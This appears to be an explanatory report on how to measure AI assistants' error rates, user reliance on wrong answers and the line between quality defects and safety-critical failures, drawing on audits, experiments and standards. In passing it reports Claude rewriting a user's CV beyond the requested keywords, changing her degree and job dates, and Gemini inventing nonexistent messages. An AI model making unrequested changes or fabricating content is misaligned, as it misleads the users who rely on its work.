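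The rule for what counts as a failure can change the result just as much. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* with the BBC. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about news. According to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Library Learning Space reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. So about 25% of the answers counted as failures without a major accuracy problem.

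Sourcing also explains much of the gap between the assistants. Tech Brew (2025) reports significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Some form of misattribution appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers and 24% of ChatGPT's. A user who never looked at the links would have noticed much less difference. Some errors would count as serious under any rule, such as Perplexity's statement that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where no law regulates it.

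A May 2026 study by the startup Forum AI found an even wider gap between overall failures and factual errors. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure depends heavily on what Forum AI counts as bias or a poor source, and reasonable people disagree about both.

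Some tests report an average score. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked free AI tools about money, Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. Because these scores are averages, 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

When a product takes orders or changes bookings, the natural unit for measuring failure is the whole task, because one mistake can leave the customer with the wrong result. If a drive-through system gets 95% of items right and its mistakes are independent, it gets everything right in only about 81% of four-item orders.

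### Who judges the answers

Professional journalists scored the news answers for the EBU. Checking 98,020 claims by hand would take too long, so Xu's team and Oumi both used AI models as judges, then had people review a sample of the results.

Two human annotators reviewed 100 of Grok's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98 after settling their own differences. Both of Grok's mistakes were too lenient, one on a claim it labelled Clear and one on a claim it labelled Vague. One mistake in 20 Clear labels is consistent with a true error rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Since 85% of all claims are labelled Clear, even a small rate of lenient mistakes among them could push the unsupported share noticeably above 11%. The annotators also checked how well Grok had split 100 overviews into claims, and found that it got only 24 of 1,379 claims wrong but missed 273 facts, so the audit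 probably left about one fact in six unscored.

Other problems make the 11% too high, and WashU (2026), the university's account of the study, calls it an upper limit. The software could not read posts on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, so a claim that came from one of them looked unsupported. About 60% of the claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted were in overviews that cited at least one such post. If those posts supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. The software also matched only 48% of claims in the climate category to their sources, mostly because weather forecasts had changed by the time it read the cited pages.

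*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of 3,474 overviews about medical questions, shows how an automated judge can be too strict. It used HallOumi, Oumi's model for detecting unsupported claims. Of the 12,175 statements HallOumi could score, it classified 47.1% as supported by the cited text. Human coders were more lenient, so the researchers corrected for HallOumi's mistakes and estimated the true share at 56.7%, with a range from 45.3% to 68.6%.

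Such a correction needs two numbers from a hand-checked sample: how often the judge accepts a supported statement (a), and how often it wrongly accepts an unsupported one (b). If the judge accepts a share m of all statements, then

true share supported = (m − b) / (a − b)

With invented values of 80% for a and 5% for b, a judge's acceptance rate of 47.1% implies a true share of about 56%. The reported range spans 23 points despite more than 12,000 scored statements, probably because a small hand-checked sample leaves a and b uncertain. Scoring more statements automatically would not reduce that uncertainty.

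The medical audit also excluded 4,996 factual statements from the calculation because Google had attached no citation to them. Counting them all as unsupported would lower the corrected share to about 40%.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of claims about health, the highest share of any category. Their judge could look for support anywhere on any page the overview cited, while the medical audit checked statements against the text Google had cited for them. They also had only 74 health overviews, drawn from trending searches. These differences, and the use of different judges, could plausibly explain most of the gap, but nobody seems to have run both methods on the same overviews.

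Webb acknowledges that judge models hallucinate too, and says that Oumi's staff checked small samples by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, the judge had no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi used GPT-5 to decide whether the answer was right, and HallOumi++, a newer version of its own detector, to decide whether the sources supported it. The article also advertises Oumi's platform for building such models, so the company gains from publicity about unsupported answers. The broadcasters also have an interest, because their report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer audits that outsiders can rerun, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, who have released their code and data.

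| Audit | Questions | Judge | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | Grok 4.1, with a human check | 11.0% of claims; 58% of overviews |
| Webb (Oumi) | SimpleQA | GPT-5 and HallOumi++, with a human check | 9% of answers wrong; 61% wrong or not fully supported |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Medical questions | HallOumi, corrected with human coding | 43% of scorable statements |
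| EBU | News questions in 14 languages | Journalists | 45% of answers |
| The Straits Times (Forum AI) | More than 3,100 news questions | Forum AI's own model | 90% of election answers on a broad rule; 36% on facts |

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of questions would give a slightly different result. If a product answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

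margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 91% across 4,326 searches, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 4,326), or about 0.9 percentage points. The range would then be roughly 90% to 92%.

Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 is based on 1,609 searches, which widens the margin of error to 1.4 points. Oumi kept only overviews whose citations all linked to exact passages that its software could find. If Google's answers tend to be more accurate when they cite exact passages, the 91% is too high, and the margin of error doesn't account for this.

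Webb's direct comparison of the two Gemini versions covers only 158 searches. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, or from about 17 to nine or ten, which could partly be luck. The share of overviews that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. That drop is harder to explain by chance, although it depends on HallOumi++ treating both versions alike.

The formula gives a margin of 0.2 points for the 98,020 claims in the Washington University audit. That is too small, because the formula assumes independent errors and errors tend to cluster within an overview. A more careful calculation would resample whole overviews, of which there were 7,491. The margin would still be small compared with the uncertainty from the unread pages, because of which the error rate could be anywhere from 5.3% to 11.0%.

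A store can use the same formula to plan its own test. To measure an error rate of about 10% to within three points, it needs about 385 scored answers. If it tests 100 questions and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean up to 300 wrong answers a month with 10,000 monthly customers.

### Repeating the same question

The Decoder notes that Google can generate different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart. A test that asks each question once cannot show whether a product is always right on nine questions in ten or right nine times in ten on every question.

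Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team scored the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance and avoiding misinformation. According to TRT Haber, the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the test began in mid-July 2026.

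Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. Their mistakes often involved facts that had changed. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

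Several models were asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022. A tester who asked only once, on a day when the model answered correctly, would have recorded no fault.

One of Gemini's errors shows why someone has to read the answers. When asked on 4 August how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the 14,526 arrivals recorded up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. An automatic check might have marked the answer as a near miss or an invented number, and neither label would have identified the mistake.

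Repeating questions and adding new ones reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Seventy days of answers to one question give a good estimate of how often a chatbot gets that question right, but not of its accuracy on other questions. A set of 22 questions is a small sample of what people ask. In response to the findings, OpenAI said it was continuing to reduce errors in newer models. Model updates are another limit, because a company can replace the model halfway through a ten-week test.

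The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, ran a broad test of AI answers to questions about UK public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, it compared responses to more than 22,000 prompts with official government sources. Many were correct, but the institute found extremely high variance and a "long tail" in every model it tested, especially on specialised or less common questions. The models also rarely admitted that they didn't know. A product like this can have a good average score because the common questions are easy, but give someone with an unusual benefits claim much worse service.

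Repeated-success measures quantify consistency as how often a system completes a task on every one of k tries, often written pass^k. If a system has an independent 90% chance of success on each try, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a 98.7% chance of success on each try.

The measure distinguishes between products that look identical in a single run. For example, assistant A might have a 90% chance of handling any customer request, while assistant B always handles 90% of request types and always fails on the rest.

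| Tries per request (invented figures) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |

Assistant B is easier to manage, because the store can find the types of request it fails on and send them to staff. Assistant A may fail on any customer's request, but a customer who tries again will probably succeed, whereas retrying a failed request with B never works.

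Trying again is less helpful when the product is an agent, a system that takes actions such as booking a flight or issuing a refund, because a flight booked to the wrong city, unlike a wrong answer, costs money to undo. Agents also work through several steps, and one with a 90% chance of getting each of eight steps right would finish about 43% of tasks without a mistake. This calculation underestimates how often agents succeed if they notice and correct their own errors, so testers get a better estimate by running the whole task repeatedly than by multiplying the success rates of the steps.

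In tests for the MIT tracker, models rated the same incidents three times, and some versions were much more consistent than others. Classifying a news report is far simpler than rebooking a flight, so that result is weak evidence about agents, but testers can measure agents the same way. They run each task several times in a test account, reset the account after each run, and report the rates for single and repeated tries together.

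### From a rate to a total

Press coverage of the Oumi study turned its error rate into very large totals. Particle's *Study Says Google’s AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* applies it to roughly five trillion Google searches a year and arrives at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation multiplies three numbers and divides by the 8,760 hours in a year:

wrong answers per hour = searches per year × share with an overview × error rate / 8,760

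Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an overview and 9% of overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If overviews appeared on only 13.7% of searches, the figure from Washington University, there would be about 7 million. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 600 million a day, which is consistent with a 9% error rate and overviews on half of all searches.

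| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong answers per hour at 9% error | At 3% error (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 80% | 41 million | 14 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |

The share has probably grown since the spring. In late October 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported that overviews appeared on more than 80% of searches, up from 50% in June 2025, citing data from the search-marketing companies Semrush, SE Ranking and seoClarity. Growth can't easily explain the whole gap between 80% and 13.7%, since the June 2025 figure was already much higher than what Xu and colleagues found the following spring. The choice of searches probably explains much of it. Trending searches are often a team's name or a couple of words, and in the university's audit only 3.4% of two-word searches produced an overview, compared with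 58% of searches of six or more words. One of the SE Ranking studies behind the coverage is about US searches for brands, which may not represent all searches either. A fair overall figure would weight each type of search by how often people make it, and only Google has that data.

The error rate is just as uncertain as the share. The 9% comes from SimpleQA's difficult questions, and applying it to all searches assumes that people looking for a football score or a shop's website get wrong answers as often as people asking about obscure museums. TechSpot also reports that Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without Google Search in Google's internal testing. Multiplying that rate by the number of searches would be a mistake, because the test excluded retrieval. If the rate for ordinary searches were 3%, there would be about 14 million wrong answers an hour at 80% coverage. That is still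 a very large number, and it includes errors about everything from a film's release date to the dose of a medicine.

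## Finding out whether users notice and act on errors

Suppose an AI product wrongly tells two shoppers that a jacket is waterproof. One has read the label and ignores the answer, while the other buys the jacket and gets soaked. An error rate counts both answers as the same failure. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure reliance, meaning whether a user accepts an output as a basis for belief or action. People are meant to rely on the product when it is right, so it is useful to measure both how often they accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

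### Ways of measuring reliance

The most direct method is to give people an assistant that deliberately answers randomly chosen questions wrong, then record their final answers. The questions are chosen at random because a product's natural mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, which people would often get wrong without the product.

Other studies record whether people check AI answers. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots and information search, participants installed a browser extension that logged which tab they were using. A button beside the chatbot opened Google results for the same question, without AI summaries. The log records actual checks, but the button probably led people to check more often than they would with an ordinary chatbot.

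*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses browsing records from 900 US adults, found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews. An average overview cites about eight sources, according to WashU. Browsing records can't show what people believed, and some may have already known the answer or compared it with the other results on the page.

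| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How much a wrong answer changes people's decisions | How people behave outside the experiment |
| Browsing records | How often people open a source in ordinary use | What they believed, and why they did not check |
| Surveys | Trust and satisfaction | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Reviews and complaints | Which errors annoy people enough to write | Unnoticed errors, and customers who say nothing |
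| Expert tests | What a product gets wrong | Whether users would believe it |

### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026) planted errors in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania. Their preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, covers 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, as opposed to using it as an aid while still thinking.

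Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

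The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. The others opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and more than half of the answers from people without a chatbot were wrong, so many participants would have made the same mistake alone. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without a chatbot to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong. If the whole drop came from the 53% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points.

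| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants showed little sign of noticing the errors. Those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without one, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

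The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure by giving some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it barely changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found more surrender under time pressure, though the estimate was imprecise. Press accounts that say people accept AI answers more readily in a hurry are therefore only partly right. Time pressure had a clearer effect on what happened after people rejected a wrong answer. With the limit, only 6.2% of people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong went on to solve the puzzle, about 12 points fewer than without the limit.

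The third experiment recruited 450 people online. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and immediately learned whether they were right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the comparison group, and also followed its right answers slightly more often. But when the chatbot was wrong, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, while people with the same rewards and no chatbot solved 64.2%.

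The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A shopper asking a store's assistant about a jacket has their own money at stake, but the assistant doesn't tell them afterwards if its answer was wrong. Ordinary use therefore probably gives people less help in spotting errors than the reward condition did, though a shopper eventually gets some feedback if a jacket described as waterproof lets in rain.

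People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. In the pooled data, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so, as were people who enjoy mental effort.

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their results come from a laboratory-style task and one kind of reasoning. The puzzles are built to mislead, unlike a question about opening hours, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time is far less reliable than most products. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how many shoppers would believe a particular false answer, but the experiments are good evidence that fluent wrong answers can leave people worse off than no answer.

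### Right answers that people do not use

People can also fail to benefit from a model that has the right answer. Researchers led by the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally choose.

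When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the comparison group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and sometimes the model mentioned the right condition but the participant didn't choose it.

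An audit that sends complete, well-written questions would miss most of this. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, so the gap may have narrowed. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly.

### Field experiments on Google Search

The Pennsylvania puzzles show how people respond to planted errors, but not what they do with a product they use every day. Two randomised experiments in 2026 changed Google Search on participants' own computers.

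Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University published a draft in August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, they enrolled 1,444 people, tracked the searches of 1,100 for seven days, and got a final survey from 956. A browser extension left Google unchanged for one group. It hid AI Overviews for a second group and redirected their searches in AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, to the regular results. It sent every search by the remaining participants to AI Mode.

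People in the AI Mode group were less satisfied with Google Search, trusted it less and found it less useful than people with the ordinary version. They also had fewer search sessions and clicked through to fewer websites. More of them searched on a rival (Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo), and more said they intended to switch to Bing. For news searches, the researchers found no clear difference in how people rated the two versions.

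These reactions don't show that people noticed wrong answers. The experiment forced them into AI Mode, which replaces the familiar page of links, so they may have disliked the format or the lack of choice. Someone looking for a shop's website, for example, would have been annoyed by a paragraph of text even if it was accurate.

In the group without AI features, the extension hid 90% of AI Overviews on the first day, but Google then changed the code of its results pages and the success rate fell to zero. Over the whole experiment, the extension hid only 51.1%. If the effect of hiding overviews is proportional to the share hidden, the experiment would have measured only about half of the full effect. Wang and colleagues found no detectable change in satisfaction in this group, but that alone is weak evidence, because the experiment could easily have missed a small change.

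Agarwal and Sen, of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, ran an experiment in which a browser extension removed Google's AI Overviews from some participants' search pages as they loaded. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Cut Clicks Without Satisfaction Gain*, 1,065 people took part for two weeks each in January and February 2026, and overviews appeared on 42% of their searches. More than 95% of the people whose overviews were removed did not notice any change. As a group, they rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it almost the same as people who still had overviews.

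However, people made 39.8% fewer clicks on ordinary results when overviews were showing, according to the June 2026 revision that PPC Land describes. This large change in what they read barely showed in what they said about the product.

Neither experiment measured the accuracy of the answers or what people believed, so neither shows how many false statements users accepted. But the Agarwal and Sen result suggests that a company that tracks only satisfaction scores could easily miss a serious accuracy problem. In the Washington University audit, more than half of overviews contained at least one claim that their sources didn't support. If users had noticed such claims and minded them, removing the overviews should have raised ratings of information quality, unless the convenience of a summary made up for the errors.

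Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that people who use its AI features "use Search more". Search Engine Journal notes that outsiders can't verify this without user-level data. Even if it is true, the features may not be the cause, because people who search a lot may be the most likely to try new features. In the August experiment, which assigned AI Mode at random, people who got it searched in fewer sessions.

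### Reviews, complaints and consumer tests

App reviews show how users describe the errors they notice. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected about three million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between January 2022 and December 2024. Keyword searches reduced these to about 20,000 that seemed to mention AI errors. A scoring program then helped pick 1,000 for two researchers to read, and they confirmed 350 as reports of hallucinations, defined broadly to include gibberish and malformed images.

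Wrong facts made up 38% of the 350 reports, nonsensical or irrelevant output 25%, and invented details 15%. Examples include a travel guide that called Paris the capital of England, a recipe app that invented a spice called "solar-salt", and an avatar with three hands. Nearly anyone would recognise these mistakes. Someone who asked for the capital of a country they knew nothing about would probably have accepted a wrong city and written no review.

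Massenon and colleagues estimate that about 1.75% of the filtered reviews report hallucinations. They divided the 350 reports they found by all 20,000 filtered reviews, but they read only 1,000 of those reviews, so the figure is correct only if the other 19,000 contained no reports. If the 1,000 had been a random sample, the rate would be 35%, or about 7,000 reviews. The program that selected them favoured likely reports, so the true rate is probably between 1.75% and 35%. Even 7,000 would be only 0.2% of the three million reviews, but that is weak evidence of how often the apps failed, because most people who use an app never review it.

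Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, against 3.5 for reviews that mentioned AI without reporting any. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the scoring program gave extra weight to low ratings and negative language, so a five-star review that mentioned a funny mistake was less likely to reach the readers. A real difference is still plausible.

User reports can misrepresent which errors are most common, because users notice some kinds more often than others. Suppose an app produces 10 garbled answers and 90 plausible but false ones, and users notice 90% of the garbled answers but only 10% of the false ones. They would notice nine of each. If they were equally likely to report either kind, garbled answers would make up about half of the reports but only a tenth of the errors.

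Even errors that users notice may not reach the company. According to Investor.bg's retelling of a Wall Street Journal report, the man whom Gemini told about nonexistent family messages was Chad Olson, from Minneapolis. He became suspicious when Gemini mentioned messages from a Priscilla and a Shirley, because he knew nobody by those names. He thought he was seeing a stranger's email and asked Gemini to write to Google about it, but Gemini failed to send the message. He told the newspaper that he now checks Gemini's answers more often.

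Vanessa Culver asked Claude to add keywords to the top of her CV. Claude also replaced City University of Seattle with the University of Washington, removed her master's degree and changed the dates of several jobs. She noticed the errors, but someone who checked only the keywords would have sent out a false CV and might never have learned why employers didn't respond.

Consumer organisations have experts score AI answers, which can catch errors that most users would miss. In 2025 Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts in the UK. The limit was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed this out. A saver who believed the wrong figure would have seen nothing odd in the reply. But Which? did not watch savers use the tools, so it can't tell how many would have paid in too much and how many would have checked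 with their bank.

A store with a chat assistant can combine these methods at modest cost by having staff score a random sample of conversations and then check what each customer did next. If the assistant wrongly called a jacket waterproof in 40 conversations and 25 of those customers bought it, compared with 10 of 40 similar customers who got the right answer, the false answer probably led to about 15 sales. Complaints would reveal only the buyers who found out that the jacket wasn't waterproof and wrote to the store.

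### Whether a more accurate product can be riskier

Pratik Verma, the founder of Okahu, a company that helps people improve their use of AI tools, told the Wall Street Journal that systems that are mostly right and sometimes wrong are "the most dangerous". Investor.bg reports his reasoning that people know not to trust a product that is always wrong. He offered no data, and his company benefits if businesses worry about errors, but the idea is reasonable. Olson began checking Gemini because he had noticed an obvious fabrication, and users of a product that makes fewer such mistakes have less reason to check it.

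The argument leaves out the fall in errors. For every 100 answers, the number of errors that users act on is

errors acted on = errors made × (1 − share that users catch)

In the Oumi test of AI Overviews, wrong answers fell from 15% to 9% after the model changed. Judging by the third Pennsylvania experiment, users catch roughly 20% of wrong answers without rewards and 42% with them. The table shows the worst case for the newer version, in which users stop checking completely.

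| | Errors per 100 answers | Share users catch | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, users check a little | 15 | 20% | 12 |
| Older version, users check carefully | 15 | 42% | 8.7 |
| Newer version, users never check | 9 | 0% | 9 |

If users caught only 20% of errors to begin with, they act on fewer errors with the newer version even if they stop checking. They act on slightly more only if they had been careful before and then stopped checking entirely. In general, if a new version cuts errors by a larger share than users used to catch, users can't end up acting on more errors per answer, even if they stop checking. The evidence that people rarely check therefore weakens Verma's claim, because their checking can't decline much further.

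The calculation covers a fixed number of answers, and people may use a better product more. If users of the newer version asked twice as many questions, they would act on 18 errors, compared with 12 for users who checked the older version's answers lightly. They would also get far more right answers, so whether they were worse off would depend on what they had used before. They might start asking about medicines as well as restaurants, which could increase the harm even if the error rate stayed the same.

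Every participant's chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong about half the time, so the study did not test whether accuracy makes people careless. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, which fits Verma's claim, but this comparison between different people does not show that accuracy caused the trust. A direct test would give different groups assistants that are wrong 5%, 20% or 50% of the time and, after a few weeks of use, have every assistant give the same wrong answer.

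The Pennsylvania figures also show that using a chatbot unquestioningly can improve results. If participants in the first experiment had behaved the same way at every level of chatbot accuracy, they would have solved 71.0% × q + 31.5% × (1 − q) of the puzzles with a chatbot that was right a share q of the time. This is more than the 45.8% they solved alone whenever q is above about 36%. With a chatbot that was right 91% of the time, they would have solved about 67%, even though they followed most of its mistakes. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

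It can therefore be sensible to check less as a product improves. A check that catches every error is worth making when the error rate multiplied by the harm from a mistake is greater than the effort of checking. At an error rate of 5%, the harm has to be more than 20 times the effort, and at 1% more than 100 times. A shopper can reasonably skip a five-minute check on a cheap jacket. A parent asking about a child's dose of painkiller should read the packet even if the assistant is wrong only once in a thousand answers.

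## Telling a quality defect from a safety-critical failure

Whether a wrong answer is worth checking depends on what could happen to someone who believes it. A quality defect is at worst a nuisance, while a safety-critical failure can injure or kill someone or cause serious damage. Engineers, regulators and the editors of incident databases all separate minor failures from serious ones, but they draw the line in different places, and some count only harm that has already happened.

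### Safety in engineering standards

Engineers define safety in terms of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international committees follow when they write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a live wire, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A product is safe if it carries no intolerable risk. A good kitchen knife is therefore safe even though it can cut someone. A product that fails every day can still be safe if its failures cannot cause harm.

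In MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, "safety-critical" applies to anything whose failure could kill or permanently disable someone, put at least three people in hospital, do significant environmental damage, or cost at least a million dollars. An injury that keeps one worker at home for a week falls below that threshold. Consumer products need a lower threshold that includes any injury, because a company can't choose or train the people who use them.

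Car makers draw a formal line between quality and safety. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers grade each possible malfunction on three scales: how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how easily a driver could avoid the harm. The grades combine into a safety level from A to D (the strictest), or into "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary quality control is enough. An airbag that inflates by mistake at motorway speed gets a D. A malfunction that could kill can still be rated QM if it matters only in a very rare situation that most drivers could handle.

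The US standards agency NIST separates quality from safety in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023). A "valid and reliable" system does what its makers intended and keeps doing it. A "safe" system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other qualities, but a system can be safe without being reliable, and vice versa. For example, a recap generator that gets dates wrong is unreliable but safe, while a recipe bot that turns any list of ingredients into a recipe may be reliable at that task but dangerous if the list includes bleach.

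### Hazards, incidents and serious incidents

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), bases its terms on whether harm has happened and how bad it is. The terms draw on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to health, property, communities, the environment, the running of critical infrastructure or legally protected rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Under Guide 51, a live wire is itself a hazard, while the OECD uses the word for events and circumstances, such as an assistant telling someone that the wire is dead.

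Neither definition sets a minimum severity. Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so a shopper who spends £80 on a jacket because an assistant wrongly called it waterproof has arguably suffered an AI incident. The word "serious" adds a threshold. A serious AI incident involves death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or comparably grave damage to rights or infrastructure. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to one. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

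A safety-critical failure is closest to a serious AI hazard, since both depend on what could happen, but the two don't match exactly. A failure that could break someone's wrist would be safety-critical, but the injury might not be "serious". Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD classes them as hazards. The database's editors define an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which would have caused harm if other road users had been in the way. The database has a separate category, "issues", for harm that has yet to occur or be detected, and its editors plan to align it with the OECD's hazards. Because the harm need only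 be alleged, an event's presence in the database shows that somebody reported a harm or near harm, but little about how severe it was.

Researchers add severity labels afterwards. The scheme from CSET, a Georgetown University center, separates tangible from intangible harm. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse, because people can observe such harm directly. An early set of CSET labels in the AI Incident Database also graded severity. "Negligible" harm meant "minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied", which nearly defines a quality defect. "Minor" meant limited damage to property, social stability or civil liberties. "Moderate" was the lowest grade to include injury, and "severe" meant that a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, or nearly did.

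On that scale, the line between a quality defect and a safety-critical failure would run just below "moderate". But "moderate" also includes material damage to someone's finances, which can happen without endangering anyone. If an assistant adds a false degree to a job applicant's CV, for example, the applicant may lose an offer worth tens of thousands of pounds. That is too serious to call a quality defect, but it isn't a safety failure because nobody is in danger. It is better to record it as a serious financial harm, separate from both groups.

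### What the EU changed in July 2026

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the term "safety component" helps determine which systems are high-risk and so subject to the strictest duties. A component can qualify because it performs a safety function, or because its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first criterion, so a component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

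New paragraphs in Article 6 exclude AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, automation, service efficiency, performance optimisation or quality control. However, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

In a gas oven, software that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out is a safety component, while software that suggests recipes on the oven's screen is not. Software sold as a convenience still counts as a safety component if it sets the cooking time and could leave the burner on all night, because its failure could be dangerous. Even then, the oven's AI is high-risk under this rule only if EU product law requires an independent assessment of the oven. A clothing store's chat assistant falls outside the rule because it isn't part of any such product.

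The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* says its new Article 6 paragraphs apply only from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament, high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products start the same day, while stand-alone high-risk systems have to comply from 2 December 2027.

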